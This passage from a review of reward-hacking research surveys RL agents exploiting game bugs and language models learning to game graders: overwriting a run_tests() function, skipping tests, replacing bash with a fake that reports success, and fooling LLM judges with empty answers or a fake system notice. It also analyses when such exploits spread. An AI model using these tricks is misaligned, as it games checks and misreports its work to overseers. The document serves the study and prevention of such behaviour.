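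The researchers also built their own trap by rewarding a simulated humanoid for how far it moved in one direction and putting a small three-sided enclosure in its way. In all ten runs with the ordinary evolution strategy, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there. With the methods that rewarded novelty, it found its way around.

A player in the Atari thread mentioned another glitch, in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge, that lets players run up the score. Conti and colleagues had tested four evolutionary methods on that game, and each had a median score of zero. The agents typically didn't earn the game's first points, let alone reach the treasure room. If the player remembered the glitch correctly, the game had a high-scoring loophole that these methods were far from finding.

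These results make it hard to claim that local search is generally good or bad at finding loopholes. The evolution strategy that found a bug worth nearly a million points in Q*bert mostly failed to learn to come up for air in another game. In both games it followed whatever raised the score next. In Q*bert that meant completing a level, which led towards the bug, but in the other game it meant shooting fish instead of surfacing.

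A search better at escaping such traps would probably find more of both good play and exploits. Some strategies in the other games could already be counted as either. In Alien, for instance, the best agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appeared to collect points for killing them. It couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

### Hide-and-seek

The longest path to an exploit came from hide-and-seek, where two teams of agents trained against each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team got a reward. After that, at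 each moment, the hiders got a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

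The researchers expected this to be the last stage. It lasted until 380 million games had been played, when the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The team called this box surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the surfing. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

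Surfing works because of how the researchers programmed movement. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it isn't touching the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the box moves too. The fault was in the environment's movement rule, not in the physics engine. The agents also exploited the engine, and some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes, but Baker and colleagues did not report when the agents discovered these tricks.

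A seeker at the start of training would have been very unlikely to surf. It would have had to drag a box to a ramp, climb up, take hold of the box from above and steer towards hiders it had never learned to look for. By 110 million games, the seekers could already drag objects and climb ramps. Surfing had little advantage while a seeker could still bring a ramp to the shelter, but once the hiders locked the ramps at the edge, only a box could carry a seeker over the wall. Even so, the last step to surfing took 270 million games, more than twice as long as all the earlier steps together.

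The researchers also repeated the training with less variety in the layouts. All six stages appeared in the three versions that kept the randomly placed walls. Without the walls, one version reached four stages and three stopped at two, with hiders using boxes as movable shields in two of those three. Agents presumably moved the same way in all seven versions, so the loophole was there each time, yet surfing appeared in only three. When the batch size, the amount of experience per update, was a quarter of the usual, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away.

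In a related game, small changes to the reward altered how long an unexpected strategy took to appear. The seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion steps of experience, the hiders learned to use the preparation period, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and box them in. The game penalised hiders for going near the outer walls after the preparation period. The strategy appeared in half the time when the researchers removed this penalty, and took twice as long when they applied it throughout the game. The penalty delayed the strategy without preventing it, because it lowered the hiders' reward for being in the corner.

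### Luck, training length and rewards along the way

Luck mattered most in the Atari case, where the method found the bug in one of three runs. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. In the simplified boat race, the dithering appeared with two unrelated algorithms and with language models of four sizes, which suggests that its discovery did not depend on a rare accident. OpenAI did not publish the number of runs for the original CoastRunners agent, so outsiders can't tell how reliably it ended up in the lagoon.

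Longer training gives a rare accident more chances to happen. Suppose that a run has a one-in-three chance of finding the bug in five hours, and that the chance stays the same in every further five hours. The probability of finding it within 25 hours is then

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. But the chance need not stay the same. Both evolution strategies often sat on a plateau for long periods, and a network that has settled at the bottom of the sea mostly produces variants that do the same. More training then means more samples of the same few behaviours.

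Hide-and-seek avoided this kind of stagnation because the opponents kept changing. When one team's strategy stopped working, training favoured a different one, so further training kept bringing new behaviour within reach. A test at 300 million games would have found no surfing, and the researchers' belief that no new strategies would emerge would have seemed correct.

Rewards along the way had the largest influence on what the agents found. They led the boat towards its circle and the Atari player towards the end of the first level, where the bug was. But in Seaquest they kept the submarine away from the surface, and in Montezuma's Revenge they came too late to guide the evolved agents. The size of the final reward mattered much less, and it hardly mattered at all for the evolution strategies, which used only the ranks of scores.

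This pattern fits the hypothesis that local search finds the loopholes close to what a policy already does. However, nobody estimated beforehand how close the boat's lagoon, the Q*bert bug or the moving box in hide-and-seek was to what the agents were already doing.

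## Two coding experiments: one loophole learned, many others barely touched

One team measured how often a language model used a loophole that let it replace the function grading its code. The model hardly ever used the loophole before training, but used it in most of its answers afterward. Another team wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and its models learned to exploit them very slowly or not at all. Both teams planted the loopholes and wanted hacking to appear without telling the models to cheat.

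### A grader the model could replace

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model answered each problem with Python code. The training program then called `run_tests()`, which ran the problem's test cases and raised an error if one failed. The model earned 3 points for code that passed and a separate 0.5 for an answer in the right format, whether or not the code worked.

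If an answer defined its own `run_tests()` function, that function overwrote the real one, so the model could get full marks for a broken solution by adding one that did nothing. The prompt's only hint of this was the function's name, which appeared in a short statement of how the program would evaluate the solution. The researchers think developers could easily make the same mistake, for example by loading the tests before running the model's code.

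An answer counted as a hack if it failed the real tests but passed its own. Any other answer that replaced the function counted as an attempt, even if the solution was correct. Before training, hacks and attempts together made up 0.09% of answers.

The team trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps. At each step, the model tried 16 problems 16 times each, or 256 rollouts. In every run without a countermeasure, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers. On test problems after training, 79% of its answers were hacks. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the function anyway, so the model overwrote its grader about 93% of the time.

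### How a rare answer became the usual one

At the starting rate, the expected number of hacks and attempts per step was

0.0009 × 256 ≈ 0.23

or about one every four steps. If the rate had stayed constant, there would have been about 18 by step 80. The chance of seeing none by then would have been about one in 100 million. The real number was presumably higher, because training raised the rate along the way. On the other hand, not every early attempt rewarded broken code, since some failed their own tests and others came with a correct solution.

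The model was therefore almost certain to try the exploit early on. Most of the 80 steps must have gone into making it common. How quickly that happens depends on the other answers to the same problem, because GRPO gives each answer an advantage that sets the direction and size of its update:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16. Suppose that every answer gets the format points, and that a share p of the group also gets the 3 points for passing. Each passing answer then has an advantage of

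√((1 − p) / p)

If a hack is the only answer to pass, p is 1/16 and the advantage is about 3.9. If eight correct solutions also pass, p is 9/16 and the advantage is about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces the same hack more than four times as strongly on a problem the model otherwise can't solve. When all 16 answers fail, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal, so on the hardest problems a hack may be the only thing training can reinforce.

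Hard problems should therefore favour hacking, and the team found that problems had to be hard enough for hacking to appear in a reasonable number of steps. They removed the problems that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts, and it succeeded in only about 20% of its attempts at the rest. The perfect record of discovery thus comes from a setting that the researchers had partly adjusted to encourage hacking.

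### Had the model really learned to replace the tests?

The model learned to write its own test functions because hacking was rewarded, not because it practised on LeetCode problems. The team checked this by training the same model on the same problems with the loophole closed. When they later tested it with the loophole open, it hacked about 0% of the time, like the untrained model.

The 79% figure comes from an evaluation in which the researchers drew the function's name at random from ten names similar to `run_tests()`, such as `verify_answer`. The model had therefore learned to look for the name in the prompt and use it, rather than memorising `run_tests()` without connecting it to grading. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some ran only the simple examples from the problem statement.

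A harder objection is that the model may have thought it was supposed to write the tests. The team tried two other prompts, with one run of each. The first explained how the function checks test cases and raises an error when one fails, and the second told the model that writing the function would overwrite the real one. Hacking appeared within 200 steps in both runs, but the final rate with the first prompt was only about 21%. Confusion about the function's purpose may therefore account for some of the original hacking, although a single run can't settle that.

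The prompt did include the function's name, the one detail that the exploit needed. A model that had to guess the name would presumably have started far below 0.09%, and might never have learned the exploit in 200 steps.

### Easier problems and different training settings

Wong, Engels and Nanda later repeated their experiment with more runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B ten times for 400 steps on the hard problems, and the model learned to hack in all ten runs. They then used easier problems, on which the model started with 49% correct answers instead of 20%. It learned to hack in only six of ten runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

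Continuing the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference. If the model started at about the same hacking rate on easy problems, 400 steps would have given it about 90 chances to try the exploit, so the runs that never learned it had almost certainly sampled it. Correct answers were common enough to compete, and the occasional hack was reinforced too weakly to take over. This counts against the hypothesis that local search finds almost any loophole on an ordinary budget, since the model did not always learn even a loophole it had tried many times.

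Wong and colleagues also built a medical task in which an exploit spread even though it earned less reward than answering correctly. Each patient's question included a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. To get the highest possible score, it would have had to answer every question correctly. Training instead made the model more likely to agree with mistaken patients, which it already did sometimes. Agreeing is easier than learning medicine, so the model was influenced more by the half point it could often get than by the full point it often missed.

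Other training settings also affect when a model starts to hack. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) assembled records of 325 runs that trained Qwen3-4B or a 0.6-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems. In most runs the loophole was again the overwritable test function. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. With the same starting model, onset also depended on the learning rate (the size of each update), the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems. More rollouts per problem could make onset earlier. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. An easy-first order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with a hack, so this result is consistent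 with the finding that easy problems protect against hacking.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to give a correct answer, a hack or something else on each problem. Reinforcing a hack on one simulated problem can make hacks more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight unseen combinations of settings. Its average error was 11%. Predictions from five real runs with the same settings had an average error of 24%, because results can vary so much between runs. A count of hacks before training is therefore a useful measure of nearness, but it isn't enough to predict the timing.

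### Twenty-six loopholes and very little hacking

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a more varied testbed and a much less successful attempt to produce hacking. EleutherAI wanted models that had learned to hack so that it could test ways of detecting and preventing it. It wrote about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. A separate secure verifier checked whether the code really worked.

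The exploits ranged from trivial to difficult. One faulty verifier skipped its tests if the code contained a particular string in a comment. Another ran the model's code first and then computed the correct outputs from the same inputs, so the code could change the inputs to ones with known answers. Every problem description also included a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the exploit could in principle be worked out.

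The group mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were fairly good at coding and fitted its budget. It tried giving the model one attempt per problem or several with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The group ruled out such prompts because they were too unlike ordinary training.

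In one example run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew, but about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier had too few tests to catch.

This null result deserves some weight because the group was trying hard to produce hacking. But it is less precise than the `run_tests()` result, because the group did not report how often the untrained models used each exploit, how many runs it tried or how long they lasted. If the runs were short, they may have ended before hacking took off, as the `run_tests()` runs would have if they had stopped at 50 steps.

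### Able to exploit, but not inclined to

Since reinforcement learning wasn't working, EleutherAI turned to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. It fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13 types. Two of the models were from the Qwen 3 family, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, and two were from GPT-OSS, a family that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

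After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to exploit the verifiers, but Qwen was far less inclined to do so unprompted. The group suspected that this was also why its Qwen models had been so slow to learn hacking from reward.

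That explanation is plausible, but it can't apply to every loophole. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the comparison, missed so many exploits that the group dropped it from further study. Yet the same model learned to overwrite `run_tests()` in every run on the hard problems.

EleutherAI planned to continue reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS 20B, but in a later experiment it used supervised fine-tuning throughout. It had run into persistent software problems when it tried to train GPT-OSS by reinforcement, and supervised fine-tuning allowed many more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. Without reinforcement learning, the results can't show whether reward alone would have led the model to the exploits, but they include the starting rates that were missing before.

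By this time the testbed had grown to about 1,200 problems. At the first checkpoint, after a single training step, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 0.03% of the problems without prompting. The group saw two exploits in around 10,000 attempts. In one, the model's function accepted an extra argument through which the verifier leaked the answer. The other contained a string that switched off the tests.

Four exploit types did not appear until a later checkpoint. They generally took more work, such as inspecting the verifier's memory while the code ran. With 64 attempts at each of the 62 problems of these types, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.08% even when none appeared. That is close to the 0.09% at which Qwen3-4B started with `run_tests()`. Thousands of attempts are therefore too few to distinguish an exploit that a model has almost no chance of finding from one that it could learn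 within a hundred steps.

The early exploits also looked accidental. At the sixth checkpoint step, three of the four exploits that the group found came with no reasoning about exploits, cheating or bypassing anything, compared with about 17% of exploits by step 44. In those three, the model had reasoned about the problem in an ordinary way and happened to produce code that the verifier wrongly accepted.

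### Other runs that missed their loopholes

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task with a visible loophole. The models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. The prompt included two files, one for the solution and one with the test, and the model had to return edited versions of both. It could cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the target. Even so, only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning, while the others got better at arithmetic.

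Qwen3-4B was one of the six models that didn't learn to cheat. The same model had learned to overwrite a test function it couldn't see, but it didn't learn to edit a test file it could see. The training settings also differed. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem and used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while the `run_tests()` experiment used sixteen answers and a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. The rates are not directly comparable, because the `run_tests()` team trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually requires a higher rate.

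Next, the researchers fine-tuned the six resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 200 of these solutions, about 1.2%, cheated. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in most of their answers within a few hundred steps. Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model from Meta stayed below 20%, and a larger Llama model almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero, which showed that those few examples had caused the increase rather than the fine-tuning as a whole.

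The examples seem to have determined the kind of cheating as well. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been given examples of o4-mini tampering with tests, nearly always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reward alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. This fits the hypothesis about nearness, but the two models also differed in size, which might explain the difference.

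Models also left some loopholes unused in other kinds of grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that planted biases in graders that score answers against a list of criteria. In two settings, the models did not exploit the bias in the usual training time. One bias favoured a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and the other favoured rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The researchers attributed the lack of exploitation to how rare these behaviours are in such tasks, and suspected that much longer training would be needed. They left longer training for future work, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

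Knowing about the exploits can help a model use them even when the prompt gives no hint. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute used programming problems vulnerable to three hacks. They first trained four models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks. When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, these models hacked at a very low rate, while the original versions never did.

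During reinforcement learning, the two Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to hack in both of their runs, while the two GPT-OSS models did not in either of theirs. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. To get models to learn to hack, Golechha and colleagues also had to switch to problems so hard that a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only about 5% of them. For the runs without hints, they also increased the number of rollouts per problem and loosened a limit on how far each update could raise an answer's probability.

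GPT-OSS did much better in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without describing the hacks. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS later replaced `bash`, the program that runs other commands, with a dummy that always reported success, which got around tests designed to resist any single trick.

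But Yudelson and Ivanov had ordered the tasks to encourage exploration, and they changed the mix as the models mastered some of them. Even then, Kimi never found a hack in SWE-Fixer, a set of software repair tasks. GPT-OSS learned to hack the same tasks by changing the test settings so that every test was skipped. Kimi had started out less inclined to hack, and the researchers had trouble finding good training settings for it. They add that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get its Claude models to discover hacks without prompts or documents about them.

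### How the two designs differed

The `run_tests()` experiment and EleutherAI's first experiment differed in so many ways that the contrast between them has several possible explanations.

| | `run_tests()` experiment | EleutherAI's first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes | One, present in every problem | 26 types spread over about 750 problems |
| Help in the prompt | The name of the grading function | A disguised hint about the exploit |
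| Model | Qwen3-4B | Mainly Qwen 3 8B and 14B |
| Correct answers at the start | About 20% | Not reported |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Several settings, values not reported |
| Exploit rate at the start | 0.09%, including attempts | Not reported |

Overwriting `run_tests()` earned full marks on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to try it on any problem. With 26 equally common types of loophole, only about ten of the 256 rollouts in each step would involve problems with any given one. If the model tried the matching exploit in 0.09% of those rollouts, it would do so about once every 110 steps, compared with once every four if every problem had that loophole.

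EleutherAI's prompts contained more hints about the exploits, but the model had to notice them and work out a different trick for each type of exploit. In the other experiment, every training prompt contained the same short statement with the same function name.

**Difficulty.** When a model can't solve a problem, it has few ways to earn reward other than a hack. A later version of EleutherAI's testbed included only problems that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, failed to solve. If the first version was similarly hard, difficulty by itself should have made hacking easier to learn.

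A higher learning rate lets a few rewarded hacks change the model more, and in the *SimHack* runs, the point at which hacking began varied with the learning rate. EleutherAI tried different settings, but without the values we can't tell whether its updates were too small to amplify a rare successful hack.

**Model.** Qwen tends not to exploit problems unless asked, which may have slowed it down in EleutherAI's runs. But the evidence on model families is mixed. Qwen3-4B readily learned one loophole but did not exploit another, while GPT-OSS failed to learn three hacks in one project and found many in another.

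Two further experiments could narrow these explanations. Researchers could train Qwen3-4B on EleutherAI's problems with the settings from the `run_tests()` experiment, which would hold the model and the learning rate fixed. They could also keep the LeetCode problems and spread 26 different loopholes among them, to test whether variety alone stops the model from learning to hack.

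## An experiment that predicted which loophole would be exploited first

The coding experiments showed that a model may learn one loophole quickly and leave many others alone, but nobody had predicted which ones it would learn. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a grader that might be fooled by 14 known patterns of empty answer. Before training, they scored each pattern and predicted that the model would exploit the highest-scoring one first.

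The grader was another language model, called a judge, which compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. Developers use judges because rule-based checkers often reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that such checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems.

But judges also accept some answers that have no content. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a judge they had fine-tuned themselves, the model's reward surged after about 450 training iterations. GPT-4o's scores for the same answers did not rise, and later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with a 72-billion-parameter judge in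 which the answers collapsed into phrases such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them.

A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a policy would exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that was more accurate than the original model, but their policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge during training. The original also accepted many empty answers in direct tests, and the researchers suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit this. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that such tests measure what a judge accepts, but not how often the policy tries it.

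### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues scored each pattern by its exposure, the product of two rates. Propensity is how often the policy produces the pattern before training has reinforced it, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it as correct. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step, N, gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

N × propensity × false-positive rate

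The experiment used 256 rollouts per step. Suppose the policy produces one pattern 2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The expected number is

256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1

Suppose the policy produces another pattern only 0.5% of the time, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The expected number is then

256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2

The pattern with the lower acceptance rate has the higher exposure, so it should collect rewards more than twice as fast as the pattern with the 90% acceptance rate. Someone who had tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

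Both factors take little compute to measure. For most patterns, the researchers chose a fixed string and asked each judge to grade it on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number in a full training run.

### Planting the patterns

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It almost never produced the patterns by itself. Of 174,760 sampled answers, only 19 fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would reward only about 0.03 exploits per step, or eight in a run of 300 steps.

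To plant the patterns, the researchers took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some of them with empty ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Thirteen of the fourteen patterns came from Huang and colleagues, including a lone "{", the single word "True", random characters, and a fake system notice telling the grader to approve the answer. The fourteenth, "Thought process:", came from Zhao and colleagues.

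Each pattern made up 6, 24 or 80 of the 2,000 examples (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%). The researchers divided the patterns into three groups at random and made three versions of the policy, rotating these doses among the groups so that every pattern had each dose once. A pattern that a judge readily accepted was therefore common in one version and rare in another. Without the rotation, how common a pattern was might have been correlated with how readily judges accepted it, for instance if judges tend to accept a format that the policy also favours.

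The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four core judges each graded all three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems, for 24 runs. Three more judges, held back to test whether the results would transfer, each graded three runs on hard problems. The other three runs were controls with no planted strings.

The judge was the only source of reward in every run. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 reserved problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

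### Which pattern took over first

A pattern took over in 12 of the 33 runs with planted strings. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. Predicting from the false-positive rate alone would have been right in 6 of the 12 runs, and from propensity alone in 2. In 5 of the 12, the first pattern to take over had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

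No pattern took over in the three control runs, although they used one of the most easily fooled judges. Nor did one take over in another run with nothing planted, which used Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. In that run, the policy produced only five empty answers in 76,800 attempts.

No planted pattern took over with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Lyu and colleagues had drawn this threshold from the core judges, and it correctly classified eight of the nine runs with the other judges as exploited or not. One of those judges accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. They predicted that its run would show no exploitation if "{" had the lowest dose, and it showed none.

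Higher exposure also brought earlier exploitation. In the 12 runs, the step at which the first pattern took over was roughly

280 / exposure

with exposure counted in rewarded answers per step. The pattern with an exposure of 3.1 in the worked example would take over at about step 90. The likely reason is that a takeover needs some number of rewards, and the pattern that earns them fastest gets there first. The number was not fixed, however. The patterns had collected anywhere from 234 to 804 rewarded answers before they took over.

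Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the more accurate of their two judges. That judge, a fine-tuned version of the other, accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. In the new experiment, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems. It learned to exploit the original judge in only one run, and in the other runs with that judge no pattern's exposure reached the threshold, as it did in that one.

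Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate looks smaller by another measure. Given one pattern that took over in the core runs and one that did not, exposure ranked them correctly 97.4% of the time and the false-positive rate 93.7%. Many of these comparisons are easy, because a pattern the judge never accepts can't take over, however often the policy produces it. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of the patterns a judge accepts will take over.

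The 12 correct predictions are also not fully independent, because every run started from one of three versions of the policy. The evidence that higher doses caused more exploitation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the core runs, patterns took over in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest.

### Tests with two patterns, and with a patch

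For a sharper test, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different rankings. They recorded which pattern they predicted would take over first and the range of steps in which it would happen. The planted strings made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs.

One string was a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and another was a claim of proof with no proof included. Each pair in the table had two runs.

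| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | First to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claimed proof | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | Neither |
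| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claimed proof | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | Neither |

Exposure correctly predicted which loophole would be exploited first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and propensity alone would have given the wrong one for the third.

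However, the researchers excluded close cases by training a policy only if one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest. They dropped another pair because exposure and propensity did not reliably disagree about which pattern would win. The predicted time ranges were also wide. For one run, the range was steps 44 to 153, and the takeover came at step 60. All six takeovers came earlier than the middle of the predicted range.

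In four further runs, the researchers repeated earlier runs but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

Two of these patches blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. The other two blocked the pattern that had taken over first in the original run, and another pattern took its place, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who closes one loophole may therefore gain little time if the next pattern has nearly the same exposure.

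Exposure failed in one run, where it predicted that the fake system notice would be exploited first. The judge accepted this notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output. The notice therefore earned little more reward than an average answer, and its use didn't grow.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation never occurred on easy problems, where the original policy had succeeded in five to seven of eight attempts, compared with one or two on hard problems. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems, far above the threshold, but did not spread.

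The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Here each group had eight answers. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is the formula from the `run_tests()` experiment with an extra factor of 7/8, which comes from a slightly different way of calculating the standard deviation. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. These rates give advantages of about 1.8 and 0.7, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

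An exploit also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it, because a rejected answer has a negative advantage. If the judge accepts the exploit with probability f, its average advantage is approximately

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. With f at 61%, the same exploit does much better than a typical answer to a hard problem (about +1.0 on average) and slightly worse than a typical answer to an easy one (about −0.06).

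Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity to get a refined score. It ranked patterns in the core runs correctly 99.3% of the time, mainly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems. The refined score still failed in the patched run where exposure had failed. It ranked the fake notice low, but it ranked the claimed proof above the "advanced algorithms" string, which was the pattern that took over.

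Part of the effect of difficulty comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated that, across about 216,000 mathematics problems, this division raised the share of the training signal that came from extremely hard or easy problems from about 14% to 25%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lyu and colleagues calculated that an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems.

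The hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions, which weakens the comparison. The judges' acceptance rates showed the same gap among problems from just one collection, but the researchers did not repeat the training with only those problems.

Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of exploit either. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for meeting the stated requirements of a short writing task and, secretly, for using the word "silver". Half of the model's answers contained "silver" by step 38 when it had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never managed, and by step 47 when it had to meet only the easiest one, which it always did. Reaching that level took longest, up to 77 steps, when the task was moderately difficult and the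 model could steadily improve.

The difference is that a model can mention silver in a good answer, whereas an empty answer to a mathematics problem replaces a real attempt and has to compete with correct solutions. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace an honest answer, but not against those that can be added to one. If every answer meets the requirements, only the secret word distinguishes them, so training has nothing else to reinforce.

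*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a related pattern for biases that add a bonus to a judge's normal score. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the setting, and earlier for features that tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of self-praise early in training were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and the self-praise bias was the last to be exploited. The normal score was presumably suppressing self-praise before the bonus could reinforce it.

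### Why another pattern could take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first takeover. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less common pattern had the higher false-positive rate, that pattern later took over from the more common one. This happened 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first takeover.

The average-advantage formula explains why. At the start of the runs with the "advanced algorithms" string and the claimed proof, the judge accepted about 21% of all answers. Each use of the string had an average advantage of about 1.0 and each claimed proof about 1.7, but the policy produced the claimed proof only about a fifth to a quarter as often.

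Once the "advanced algorithms" string fills most of each group, the judge's overall acceptance rate approaches 61%. That string is then no better than the average answer, and its advantage falls to about zero. The judge still accepts the claimed proof 90% of the time, which gives it an advantage of about

(0.90 − 0.61) / √(0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 0.6

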